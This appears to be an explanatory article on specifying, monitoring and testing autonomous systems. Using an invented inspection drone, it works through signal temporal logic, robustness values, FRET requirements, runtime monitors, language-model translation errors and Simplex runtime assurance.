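# Specifying, monitoring and testing autonomous systems under degraded and contested conditions

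## What does it mean to verify an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a delivery drone, driverless car, warehouse robot or planetary rover, that carries out a delegated task without continuous human control. The safety of an ordinary aircraft or car depends partly on the person at the controls, who can notice a problem and act. An autonomous system has no such person, or has one who checks on it only occasionally. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes how this shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. They need evidence before deployment that the system will behave acceptably in situations nobody has watched it handle. To produce that evidence, they use formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking programs and machines),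 control theory, and testing hardware until it fails.

### The control loop

Every autonomous system runs a loop. Sensors take readings, and software uses them to estimate where the machine is and what surrounds it. A controller uses that estimate to choose an action. Motors or brakes carry out the action, which changes the next readings. The Department of Defense calls this cycle by its military name, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), and points out that only observing and acting interact with the physical world. Orienting and deciding happen entirely in software.

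Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write the first half of the loop as two equations:

$$o_t = g(s_t, e_t), \qquad \hat{s}_t = h(o_t)$$

At time $t$ the machine is in some true state $s_t$, such as its position. The sensor function $g$ produces an observation $o_t$, for example a camera image, which depends on both $s_t$ and the surroundings at that moment, $e_t$. The perception function $h$ turns the observation into an estimate of the state, $\hat{s}_t$. The controller never receives $s_t$, so it computes its action from $\hat{s}_t$. Much of the difficulty in verifying autonomous systems arises because the estimate can differ from the true state.

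Peper and colleagues treat $g$ and $h$ as black boxes and the controller as known and deterministic. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the system similarly, with a neural network for perception that feeds a conventional controller and a conventional model of how the vehicle moves. Engineers train the perception model on examples because nobody has managed to write down what a pylon looks like in every light and weather, whereas they can write down how a vehicle brakes. Such a *learned perception component* is a trained model, usually a neural network, that turns sensor data into estimates of the world. The deciding step can also include learned parts, and the Department of Defense counts machine-learned controllers among the black boxes whose interactions are hard to predict.

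Checking the components one at a time is not enough, because the steps form a loop. According to the guidebook, noise, delay or miscalibration in one component can grow into problems for all the others. The results listed there include integrated systems that fail even though every component is "fully functioning", and testers who overestimate capability because they gave each component ideal inputs.

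From here on, we use the example of an invented inspection drone that photographs structures on a site and must not cross the site's boundary. It has a camera, a neural network that interprets the images, a satellite navigation receiver and a radio link to an operator. Its top speed is 15 m/s, and it takes at most 0.4 s to react before braking at 5 m/s². These figures determine how late the drone can begin to stop, but only if its position estimate is good.

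To ask whether the drone is safe, engineers first need a *specification*, a statement of required behaviour precise enough that a recorded run either satisfies or violates it. "Fly carefully" is too vague, but "the drone stays inside the boundary for the whole flight" works once somebody has supplied the boundary's coordinates. This specification is also an *invariant*, a condition that must hold at every moment of operation. Slides for a Brown University course on embedded systems show how to turn a vague safety requirement into an invariant by describing the bad event in a form that a computer can evaluate, then requiring that it never happen. In their example, a device should send a status message every 200 ms, and the bad event is two consecutive messages more than 290 ms apart, which a small program can detect. Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for conditions over time, can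 express more complicated requirements.

A *typed interface* is a declared format for messages between parts of a system. It specifies the permitted values, units, reference frame and validity, which a machine checks so that a height in feet cannot be mistaken for a height in metres. The *operational envelope* is the set of conditions in which a system is approved to work, such as daylight and wind below a stated speed. For automated driving, engineers call it the operational design domain.

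### Verification, validation and testing

Verifying a system means checking that it meets its specification, which for NASA means each "shall" statement in the approved requirements. *Validation* means checking that the specification was the right one, so that the finished product serves its intended purpose in its intended environment. People confuse the two often enough that NASA's systems engineering guidance has a section on the difference.

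*Testing* is one way of gathering evidence for either purpose, along with analysis, inspection and demonstration. It directly shows only what happened in the sampled runs.

A drone that never takes off satisfies the boundary invariant, so it would pass verification against that specification, though no customer would accept it. More realistic specifications can also fail to capture what is wanted. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the hypothetical example of systems engineers writing requirements for a robot arm that must pick up a tool and avoid everything else in its workspace. They write "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool". A tool is an object, so no arm can satisfy both. If they instead list the objects to avoid, the arm may hit anything they forgot to list. If they delete the autonomous behaviour from the requirements as untestable, the designer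 has to guess what the arm should do. The guidebook attributes some of this to habit, because operating concepts have always left a lot unsaid and relied on human operators to fill in the gaps.

Verification cannot fix a specification like that. NASA acknowledges that systems sometimes pass verification and then fail validation, which leads to rework and delay. Its main remedy is to write a solid account early on of how people will use the system, and to keep revising it with them.

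"Verify" and related terms mean different things in different fields. NASA counts a successful test against a "shall" statement as verification. Researchers in formal methods tend to reserve the word for something stronger, an argument that covers every possible run of a mathematical model. Peper and colleagues use "validate" for checking whether a guarantee they have derived holds on data from the place of deployment.

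Tests produce information at discrete points, as NASA puts it, and leave the space between the points unexamined. If the inspection drone completes a long series of flights without crossing the boundary, its testers have learned only about those flights, in that wind and with that satellite reception. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, cited in course slides from the University of Washington (2014), said in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. The same slides quote his colleague Donald Knuth, who warned about some of his own code, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." The problem Knuth raises, that a proof doesn't replace testing, is less familiar and arguably more serious for machines that move about in the world.

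### How a proof about a model becomes a fact about a machine

Nobody proves anything about a drone directly. A proof concerns a mathematical model of the drone, in which it is perhaps a point that moves at no more than 15 m/s and slows at exactly 5 m/s² after at most 0.4 s. Something has to connect that point to the object with propellers. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the connection a compact form. They study cyber-physical systems, meaning systems in which software controls physical equipment, and they start from four ingredients:

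- $w$, the real system
- $e$, the conditions it meets in operation
- $m$, the model
- $x$, the material that engineers used at design time, such as training data and calibration logs

An *abstract guarantee* $\hat{G}$ is a property of the model and the design-time material. An *operational guarantee* $G$ is a property of the real system in its real conditions. An *assumption* $A$ is a statement about all four together, $u = (w, e, m, x)$. Then:

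$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \wedge (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G)$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". In words, if the proof holds for the model, and the assumptions hold for this pairing of model and machine, then the property holds for the machine.

Suppose a mathematician proves that the drone in a model always stops inside the boundary. The proof might assume that the real drone's brakes deliver 5 m/s² with a full battery and a tailwind, and that its position estimate is never wrong by more than a stated distance. If either assumption is false, the proof is still valid and the real drone may still stop in time, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect that it will.

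Li and colleagues require an assumption to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show it to be wrong. They therefore excluded statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably" from their data. Their example of an acceptable assumption is "no distribution shift", which means that the data in operation follow the same statistical distribution as the data used to train and calibrate the model. Statistical tests can detect a violation of this assumption. Testing can thus check whether a proof's assumptions are true, which the proof itself cannot do.

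The proof needs each assumption in $A$, but its conclusion follows only when all the necessary assumptions hold, including any missing from $A$ because nobody wrote them down. It therefore matters a great deal whether researchers write their assumptions down. To find out, Li and colleagues collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, an architecture in which a trusted monitor can take over from an unverified controller. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand and gave each one or more topic tags.

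Assumptions about the model account for 53.8% of the 637 assumption tags that the team applied, while sensing and perception together account for 8.5%. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety claims than of those supporting claims about performance or feasibility. Li and colleagues conclude that papers often leave sensing and perception assumptions underspecified. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare and typically concerned properties fixed in training, such as a limit on how much the network's output can change when its input changes slightly. Most papers covered the network with a general assumption about the model, so when a guarantee fails, a reader cannot tell whether the network caused the failure.

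For contrast, the survey singles out a 2021 paper by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay on controllers that must handle missing measurements. The paper's safety guarantee holds under an explicit condition on the losses, for example that at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements go missing. An engineer can check that condition against a log from a real sensor.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's manual tagging is subjective and that their broad "system abstraction" tag may have included assumptions that belonged under sensing. Their search terms probably favoured theoretical work over reports of deployed systems, and page limits may explain some of the omissions. An engineering team may well keep a careful budget for sensor error that never appears in a conference paper. The percentages therefore describe research writing and are weak evidence about industrial practice. Omitting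 assumptions is harder to excuse in a published proof, because somebody who wants to reuse the guarantee often has only the paper to go on.

Ingenuity, the small helicopter that NASA flew on Mars, illustrates how a sensing assumption can fail in use. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), engineers designed its navigation system to track visual features through a downward-facing camera over pebbly but flat ground. They planned for up to five flights, but its 72nd and last, in January 2024, was over steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. About 20 seconds after take-off, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. One of its main requirements was to provide velocity estimates accurate enough for a gentle landing, but the helicopter touched down with high horizontal speed. It then most likely pitched and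 rolled on the slope, snapping all four rotor blades, though the investigators stress that other sequences also fit the data. On their preferred account, the design was adequate for the terrain engineers had assumed, but the helicopter had moved beyond it. The 71 earlier flights had not shown whether it could navigate safely over bare sand.

### Degraded and contested conditions

Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, told the American Geophysical Union that the root cause was "degraded navigation due to visually bland terrain", SpaceNews reported. This was a *degraded condition*, meaning a loss of sensing, communication or function through failure or environment. A *contested condition* is instead one that an adversary creates and adapts, such as jamming, which drowns a signal in noise, or spoofing, which supplies a counterfeit signal that the receiver accepts as genuine.

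A fault and an attack can look identical from inside the machine. The inspection drone may lose its satellite signal because a steel structure blocks the sky or because somebody nearby has switched on a jammer, and the receiver registers the same loss either way. They differ in what counts as evidence, because an adversary can adapt to a remedy and a fault does not. If low sun blinds the camera and the engineers respond by relying on satellite navigation at that hour, the remedy keeps working against the sun. But an adversary can watch the drone, learn about the remedy, and start jamming at exactly that hour.

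This undermines a standard argument for redundancy. Two sensors that fail independently will seldom fail together by chance, so adding a second sensor greatly reduces the risk from faults. But an adversary can make both fail at once, and can wait to do so until the drone is flying at full speed towards its boundary. Similarly, records of ordinary dropouts may support an assumption of the kind Yang and Ozay state, that at most $k$ measurements are missing in every $m$, but that limit does not hold against an adversary who is free to block one more.

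The labels in Li and colleagues' survey show how easily the distinction between random failures and attacks is lost. The guarantee tags separate reliability, which concerns random failures, from security, which concerns adversaries, but a single assumption tag covers faults, attacks, spoofing and dropouts, together with "their rates". That tag groups dropouts, whose rate engineers can estimate, with attacks, whose rate the attacker chooses. Security made up only 1% of the guarantee tags, which is unsurprising because the survey excluded research on the security of such systems.

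Defence policy makes the distinction, at least for computer networks. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, excerpted in the department's guidebook, calls for repeated cyber testing to verify that a weapon system is resilient in "contested cyberspace". The directive also requires monitoring after a system enters service, to identify when changes in the design or operating environment call for more tests.

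## How is a requirement written so that a machine can check it?

The inspection drone's engineers might begin with a sentence such as "if the drone loses its position, it shall slow down promptly". A program can't check a flight log against that sentence until the engineers decide how large the position error must be, and for how long, to count as losing position, what speed counts as slow, and when the clock starts. They might decide that if the position error stays above 10 m for 2 s, the speed must fall below 1 m/s within 5 s of the start of that period.

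The requirement now includes numbers, but two careful readers could still disagree about whether a particular flight met it. Writing it in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for requirements on measured quantities over time, removes this ambiguity because each formula has exactly one meaning.

### From a sentence to a formula

A formula in signal temporal logic is true or false of a trace, which is a record of measured values at regular time steps. The smallest formulas are comparisons at a single moment, such as $e > 10$, where $e$ is the position error in metres, or $v < 1$, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second. "Not", "and", "or" and "if ... then" combine them as in ordinary logic. Three more operators deal with time. Each has a window $[a,b]$, here in seconds, counted from the moment $t$ at which the formula applies:

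- $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("always") is true if $\varphi$ holds at every moment from $t+a$ to $t+b$.
- $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("eventually") is true if $\varphi$ holds at one or more moments from $t+a$ to $t+b$.
- $\varphi\,U_{[a,b]}\,\psi$ ("until") is true if $\psi$ holds at some moment from $t+a$ to $t+b$, and $\varphi$ holds at every moment from $t$ up to that one.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, take "until" as basic and build the others from it. "Eventually $\varphi$" is "true until $\varphi$", and "always $\varphi$" is "not eventually not $\varphi$". The drone's requirement becomes:

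$$G\big(\,G_{[0,2]}(e > 10) \rightarrow F_{[0,5]}(v < 1)\,\big)$$

The outer $G$ has no time window, so it covers the whole flight. The inner $G_{[0,2]}$ is true at any moment from which the error stays above 10 m for 2 s, and the 5 s window of $F_{[0,5]}$ starts at that same moment.

Writing the requirement as a formula exposes choices that the sentence left open. The outer operator makes the 5 s clock start at every moment when the error is above 10 m, so if the error stays there for a minute, the drone must drop below 1 m/s at least once every 5 s. Engineers who want the clock to start only when the error first crosses 10 m can use an operator that is true only at the crossing, which Ye and colleagues call "rise".

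The formula also lets the drone slow to 0.9 m/s for an instant and then speed up again. Replacing the last part with $F_{[0,5]}G_{[0,10]}(v<1)$ would require it to stay below 1 m/s for 10 s. "Until" requires $\psi$ to come true within the window, so using it to keep the drone slow while its position is bad can reject correct behavior. For example, a drone that hovers correctly through a two-minute signal loss violates $(v<1)\,U_{[0,60]}\,(e\le 10)$ because the signal returns after the 60 s window.

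### The robustness value

A bare true or false hides how close the call was. The *robustness value*, written $\rho$, is a number saying by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula, and a negative value means violated. Schirmer (2025), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a doctoral thesis based on work with drones at the German Aerospace Center, gives the standard rules for computing it:

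- A comparison scores its margin, so $e > 10$ scores $e - 10$ and $v < 1$ scores $1 - v$.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- "Always" takes the lowest score in its window, and "eventually" takes the highest.
- "Until" scores each moment in its window by the lowest of $\psi$'s score then and $\varphi$'s scores before it, and takes the highest result.

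"If $A$ then $B$" means "not $A$, or $B$", so it scores $\max(-\rho(A), \rho(B))$. Take a flight in which the error exceeds 10 m by at least 2 m throughout the 2 s, with a smallest excess of exactly 2 m. The trigger scores 2, which "not" turns into −2. If the lowest speed in the 5 s window is 0.4 m/s, then for that starting moment:

$$\rho = \max(-2,\ 1 - 0.4) = \max(-2,\ 0.6) = 0.6$$

The drone met the rule with 0.6 m/s to spare. If its lowest speed had been 3 m/s, the value would have been $\max(-2,\ 1-3) = -2$, which is a violation. The outer "always" takes the lowest value over all starting moments, so a single number describes the worst moment of the flight.

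In Schirmer's theorem, a run satisfies a formula exactly when the formula's value is zero or more. This fails when the value is zero, because negating a formula only reverses the sign of its value, so the formula and its negation would both count as satisfied. Engineers do better to treat zero as undecided.

The maximum also compares quantities in different units. In the violation, one −2 is in metres and the other is in metres per second. Logging the speed in km/h would change the slow flight's score from 0.6 to 2.16, even though the flight itself would be the same. The usual correction is to divide each margin by a reference amount in the same unit, which leaves numbers without units. If the reference amounts are the two thresholds, 10 m and 1 m/s, the trigger contributes −0.2 instead of −2. The slow flight still scores 0.6, but the fast one now scores −0.2.

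Scaling by a positive factor never changes the sign of the robustness score, so the verdict stays the same. It does change which violations look worst, which affects automated searches that use the score to find failing runs. The logic doesn't determine how many metres of position error matter as much as 1 m/s of speed, so someone has to judge that.

### Structured English and streams

Few engineers write temporal logic for a living. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them write restricted English, called FRETISH, and generates the logic for them. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, describe five fields in a fixed order: scope (usually a mode of operation), condition, component, timing and response, with the word "shall" after the component. Newer versions add a field for probability. The drone's rule might read:

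`Upon position_lost Drone shall within 3 seconds satisfy speed < 1`

Here `position_lost` becomes true once the error has stayed above 10 m for 2 s, so the deadline shrinks from 5 s to 3 s. A dip in speed during the first 2 s no longer counts, which is probably an improvement. FRET draws a diagram of what the sentence means, and *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes a simulator for trying the sentence out. FRET can also pass requirements to a model checker, which searches a model of the system for violations, or to a tool that generates runtime monitors.

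Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, applied FRET to a robot that helps people get dressed. They began with 146 requirements from a hazard analysis and ended with 117 distinct ones after splitting sentences that contained several obligations and merging those that meant the same thing. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of questions to an expert on the robot. "Timely" became 5 ticks of the system's clock in one requirement and 30 seconds in another. A requirement to detect potential collisions "with a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9, based on the expert's laboratory experience, which lets the robot miss one potential collision in ten. Reviewers may well object to that threshold, which they could not do when the requirement only said "high".

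FRET's defaults can surprise users. Farrell and colleagues note that when a requirement omits the timing field, FRET generates a formula that uses "eventually". Their example requires an aircraft engine controller to satisfy its control objectives under sensor faults. It specifies no timing, so the formula sets no limit on how long the controller may take to satisfy them.

Schirmer's thesis also covers stream-based languages, which look more like spreadsheets than logic. In RTLola, sensor readings arrive as input streams, formulas compute output streams from them, and a trigger sends a message when a condition becomes true. Schirmer counts successive altitude violations with one line, which adapts to the drone's position error:

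`output lost := if error <= 10.0 then 0 else lost.offset(by: -1, or: 0) + 1`

The `offset` term fetches the stream's own previous value, or 0 if there is none. At ten readings a second, a count of 21 means the error has stayed above 10 m for 2 s.

Streams can also compute averages and totals over a moving window, which signal temporal logic cannot do directly. An attacker could repeatedly push the drone's position error above 10 m for 1.9 s and then let it drop. These bursts would never trigger the rule as written, but a stream that adds up the time spent above 10 m over the last 20 s would catch them.

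Schirmer compares a three-line RTLola monitor with a handwritten equivalent of about 40 lines. The handwritten version needs its own timer thread, which makes it easy to introduce errors in how the threads interact. For a large class of specifications, tools can also calculate a monitor's maximum memory use before the flight. However, Schirmer notes that most of the tools are academic, the languages keep changing, and no single tool covers every kind of property.

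### Translation by language models

Several recent experiments have measured how often language models make mistakes when translating requirements from ordinary prose into formulas. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) used 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave 15 requirements to six models, five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. Both experiments used linear temporal logic, which is related to signal temporal logic but is older, uses true-or-false statements and does not measure elapsed time. Ye and colleagues tested translation into signal temporal logic.

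| Experiment | Requirements | Share of formulas wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 112 aerospace requirements without explicit timing | 56.2% for GPT-4o prompted directly; 11.6% with a structured intermediate step |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 from software documents | 17% (GPT 5.2) to 37% (GPT 5-mini) per attempt |
| Ye and colleagues, DeepSTL benchmark | Timed, with abstract signals | 34.0% for Claude Opus 4.7; 48.5% for GPT-5.4; 18.6% for a small specialised model |
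| Ye and colleagues, STL-Bench benchmark | Timed, with physical units; 100 English cases judged by people | 47% for Claude Opus 4.7 and for the specialised model |

The rows are not directly comparable. The DeepSTL figures come from automatic matching against a reference formula, which can mark a correct but differently written answer as wrong. On STL-Bench, automatic matching accepted only 26% of Claude's English formulas, while human judges accepted 53% of their sample. Newer models have replaced most of those tested and may do better.

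Even so, the drone's requirement is the harder kind. Ma and colleagues left out sentences with explicit deadlines because their logic could not express them. Ye and colleagues focused on deadlines and units, so a model has to convert "half an hour" to 1,800 s and 10,000 ft to 3,048 m before it can write the formula. The best systems still got about half the cases wrong.

GPT-4o found 98.5% of the basic facts in the spacecraft requirements but often combined them incorrectly. Under one requirement, a spacecraft averages the angles from two navigation modules "unless" it switches to one module or regains its satellite signal. An expert's translation made the averaging continue *until* one of those events occurred. GPT-4o made the absence of both events part of the condition that triggers averaging, and omitted the requirement that averaging continue until one occurs. In an example from *RESTL*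 (2025), a model translated "remains less than 0.3" using "eventually", so a single reading below 0.3 would satisfy the requirement.

A structured step between the written requirement and the formula helps a lot. Ma and colleagues had the model break each requirement into a tree of modes, conditions and facts, and fixed rules then turned the tree into a formula. Thirteen formulas were still wrong, and engineers corrected them within ten minutes using a diagram of the tree. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) recommends FRETISH as the intermediate step for the same reason.

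The worrying errors are formulas that look right but pass runs they should fail. Newcomb and Ochoa recorded 23 of them. In their clearest example, the requirement was that operators may override a system manually except under two special conditions. GPT 5-mini wrote, in effect, "if neither condition is active, override is permitted". When either condition is active, the "if" part is false, so the whole formula is true even if the system wrongly permits an override. A single made-up trace, with a special condition active and the override permitted, would have exposed the mistake. A few such traces, some that must pass and some that must fail, are an easy way to test any formula.

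### Rules that pass for the wrong reason

People write rules with the same weakness. Suppose the drone flies for a month over open ground and its position error never exceeds 3 m. Every flight satisfies the rule because the rule's trigger never occurs. Each flight also has an unscaled robustness value of at least 7, far better than the 0.6 of the flight that lost its position and slowed down. These scores give no evidence about whether the drone slows down when it loses its position. Testers should therefore count how often each trigger occurred and report "not exercised" separately from "passed".

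The end of a log can also produce a false pass. Under the rules that Schirmer adopts for finite traces, any comparison beyond the last recorded moment is false, with a value of minus infinity. Suppose the drone loses its position and crashes 1 s later, ending the recording. The log never shows the 2 s of large error that the trigger needs, so the trigger is false for that last second and the requirement passes there with a value of plus infinity.

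A *three-valued verdict* avoids this. It is "true" if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "unknown" otherwise. The log that ends in a crash gets "unknown", which should prompt someone to inspect it. During a flight, if a drone is still moving at 6 m/s 4 s after losing its position, the verdict is also "unknown", and it becomes "false" if the fifth second passes without the speed dropping below 1 m/s. Schirmer describes a finer version that splits "unknown" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending on whether an obligation is outstanding. The trouble with FRET's default timing is that it means "eventually" without a deadline, which no finite log can make false.

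A requirement must also account for missing sensor data. If the satellite receiver stops reporting, a monitor cannot evaluate $e > 10$. The monitor can mark that condition "unknown" and evaluate the rest of the formula, which is sometimes enough to decide whether the rule holds. For example, if the speed has already dropped below 1 m/s within the time limit, the rule holds whatever the error was.

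RTLola instead makes the author choose a substitute, such as the last reading or a fixed default, and rejects a specification that combines two readings when one of them may not have arrived. It cannot check whether the substitute is safe. Two of Schirmer's teaching examples replace a missing average with zero. One warns when fewer than seven satellites are in range, so missing data triggers the warning. The other warns when average altitude exceeds 180 m, so if the altimeter stops reporting, the drone appears to be on the ground and no warning is given. For the inspection drone, treating a missing position error as a large one is the cautious choice.

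Other defects appear only when engineers consider several requirements together. Suppose a second rule makes the drone fly home at 5 m/s or more when its battery runs low. A *consistency* check tests whether at least one run could satisfy every requirement. These two rules pass, because a flight with a full battery can satisfy both. A stricter *realisability* check tests whether a controller could satisfy every requirement whatever the surroundings do, choosing each action without knowing the future. No such controller exists for these two rules, because the battery may run low just as the drone loses its position. The requirements for the robot arm in the Department of Defense's guidebook fail even the consistency check, because the arm must grasp a tool without touching any object.

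The original rule is realisable, but perhaps not by the controller its writers had in mind. When the error first passes 10 m, a controller cannot know whether it will stay above 10 m for 2 s. If the controller waits to find out while the drone is flying at 15 m/s, it then needs up to 0.4 s to react and 2.8 s to brake to 1 m/s. That makes up to 5.2 s in all, which is just too late. The drone can still comply if it always flies slower than 14 m/s, or if it starts braking before the 2 s are up, though it would then also slow down for errors that would have cleared up by themselves. A checking tool can find this problem only if somebody has given it the reaction time and braking limit. FRET includes a realisability check, but it can use only the facts that its users have formalised.

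### Normal, degraded and emergency modes

Whether the drone should slow down or fly home depends on its mode. In a *degraded* mode, the drone has lost some function but can continue or wait safely; in an *emergency* mode, it has to end the flight. Each mode needs its own requirements. In FRET, the scope field specifies the mode, as in "in nominal mode", while Ma and colleagues translate a mode into the "if" part of an implication. A mode therefore has the same weakness as any other trigger, and when the drone is in none of the modes, only the requirements that apply in every mode still apply.

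Farrell and colleagues found such a gap in the aircraft engine controller. Its source documents named a nominal mode and a mode for preventing surge and stall, but did not specify when to switch between them. As a result, 38 of the 42 formal requirements had no scope. By contrast, requirements for a mechanical lung ventilator specified many of the mode switches, such as the switch from start-up to self-test at the next time step after initialisation.

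Priorities are easy to get wrong because several notations appear to express them but don't. FRET lets users place one requirement under another as parent and child, but *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?* (2022) explains that these links are for tracing and don't affect meaning. In an ordinary behaviour tree, a robot tries the "fallback" branch only after the main plan fails. Schirmer's temporal behaviour trees, which combine formulas into plans, also have a fallback node, but a trace can satisfy it by satisfying either branch. A drone that skips its landing and goes straight to the contingency plan therefore passes the check.

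The dependable way is to write the priority into the conditions. Let $m$ mean that the battery is too low to reach the landing pad and $d$ mean that the position is lost. For the invented drone, the rules could be:

| Mode | Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | $m$ | Land within 60 s |
| Degraded | $d \wedge \neg m$ | Speed below 1 m/s within 3 s |
| Normal | $\neg d \wedge \neg m$ | Speed at most 15 m/s while photographing |

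Exactly one row of the table applies at any moment, and emergency mode takes precedence over degraded mode. The site boundary is an invariant that holds in every mode, so it stays outside the table.

Requirements can still conflict when the drone switches modes. If the battery runs low 1 s after the drone enters degraded mode, the drone must still slow down within the original 3 s limit, which may conflict with the emergency landing. Changing the degraded requirement to $F_{[0,3]}(v < 1 \vee m)$ lets an emergency cancel it. Someone writing this exception in prose will probably use "unless", the word that GPT-4o misread in the spacecraft requirement.

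Some teams rank their requirements and compare runs on the most important one first, using the next only to break a tie. This can help a planner choose between two bad options. But an acceptance test, which decides whether a system is approved, must end in a pass or a fail, so somebody still has to write down which violations are tolerable and when.

All of these rules also depend on the true position error, which the drone cannot measure. It has only the receiver's estimate of that error. If a spoofed receiver reports an error of 2 m, the drone stays in normal mode, and a monitor using that figure will find no violation. Testers can find the violation afterwards if they tracked the drone independently from the ground.

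## How does a runtime monitor keep an invariant true?

The monitors that Schirmer describes send a message when a requirement fails, but a message doesn't stop a drone. To keep an invariant true, a monitor must be able to take control of the machine while there is still time to prevent the violation. The best-known design for this is the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers first used to upgrade the control software of running systems without endangering them. It has three parts:

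- The *unverified controller* does the actual work. It might be a neural network, a complicated planner or a human pilot. Nobody has proved that its commands are safe.
- The *fallback controller* is simpler and trusted. On the inspection drone, it brakes to a halt and hovers.
- The *monitor* reads the estimated state and the proposed command, and selects which controller's command goes to the motors.

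Each step of the control loop then runs as follows:

1. The unverified controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the machine would reach by carrying it out.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, the monitor discards the command and the fallback controller takes over.
5. The fallback controller stays in charge until the machine satisfies a return rule, for example that it has stopped well inside the boundary.

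The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe. The monitor switches to the fallback controller whenever a proposed command would take the system out of this region. The safety proof is by induction. The system starts in the region, every command the monitor accepts keeps it there, and the fallback controller never takes it out. The system is therefore safe at every step, whatever the unverified controller proposes.

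This argument doesn't depend on how the unverified controller works, so a team can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the proof. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point this out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, but they also warn that the architecture is no substitute for having some confidence in the controller to begin with.

### Why "safe now" is too late

A monitor that checks only whether the drone is inside the boundary would pass a drone that is 10 m from the boundary and flying straight at it at 15 m/s, even though nothing can keep that drone inside. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that hasn't yet hit a wall but is two feet from it and travelling at 100 miles per hour. They distinguish the states that satisfy the invariant now from the smaller set of states from which the machine can keep satisfying it, given the limits of its brakes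 and motors.

That smaller set, $R$, has to be *forward invariant* under the fallback controller, which means that a machine that starts in it never leaves:

$$x(t_0) \in R \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in R \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_0$$

For the invented drone, the edge of $R$ depends on speed. At its top speed of 15 m/s, the drone flies on for up to 0.4 s before it begins to brake, and then slows at 5 m/s²:

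$$15 \times 0.4 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 5} = 6 + 22.5 = 28.5\ \text{m}$$

The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback controller before the drone gets closer than 28.5 m. The 0.4 s has to cover every delay in the chain, including the wait for the monitor's next check. The margin falls quickly with speed, to 4.5 m at 5 m/s, if the unverified controller can't speed the drone up during the delay.

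This calculation assumes that the drone knows exactly where it is. If its position estimate can be wrong by 3 m, the monitor must switch at an estimated distance of 31.5 m. If the satellite signal drops out, the drone has to navigate by adding up its own movements, and the error in its estimate grows. Once the estimate may be wrong by another 30 m, the monitor must switch at $28.5 + 3 + 30 = 61.5$ m.

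A monitor that kept using a margin of 31.5 m could not guarantee that the drone stays inside the boundary. When the estimate reads 31.5 m, the drone could already be 1.5 m outside, in which case it would stop 30 m outside. The monitor would have worked as designed, and its log would show that the drone stopped 3 m inside. Because the monitor relies on the state estimate, the margin has to grow with the error in that estimate.

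### A region proved in advance

The monitor can apply its switching rule only if someone has shown that the system can recover from every state in the recoverable region. The arithmetic above is nearly enough to show this for a drone that brakes in a straight line, but for anything more complicated, engineers want a proof, preferably one that a computer has checked.

A group at NASA's Langley Research Center built a general proof of this kind. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, describe the whole Simplex arrangement in a logic for systems that mix software with physical motion, and use a theorem prover to check every step. Let $S$ be the safety property, $M$ the condition under which the unverified controller may stay in charge, and $G$ the condition that the fallback controller needs when it takes over. The framework reduces the safety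 of the complete system to three proofs:

- At the start, $S$ holds, and so does $M$ or $G$.
- If the unverified controller runs from a safe state and the monitor checks $M$ at least every $\tau$ seconds, $S$ stays true, and $G$ holds whenever $M$ has become false.
- From any state in which $G$ holds, the fallback controller keeps $S$ true for as long as it runs.

The $\tau$ matters because a real monitor checks the machine only at intervals, and the machine keeps moving between checks. In the group's worked example, a vehicle accelerates towards a wall at up to $A$ and must stop within a distance $L$. The researchers found while attempting the proof that they needed to limit the time between checks to $\tau = \sqrt{L/A}$. A vehicle starting from rest at full acceleration covers half of $L$ in that time, and it needs the other half to stop.

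The same group applied the framework to drones. In one example from Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a drone meets another aircraft head-on, perhaps in a street between tall buildings, and its fallback controller moves it sideways. To keep a separation of $D$, the drone must start moving while the gap is still larger than

$$D + 2V_{\max}\left(\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2D}{A}}\right)$$

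Here $\sqrt{2D/A}$ is the time the drone needs to move $D$ sideways at acceleration $A$, and $2V_{\max}$ is the fastest speed at which the two can approach each other. The proof assumes nothing about the unverified controller except a speed limit. The models are still simple, since the aircraft moves in only one or two dimensions and the monitor knows the positions exactly. The group says it leaves aside the many difficulties of deploying such a system in industry.

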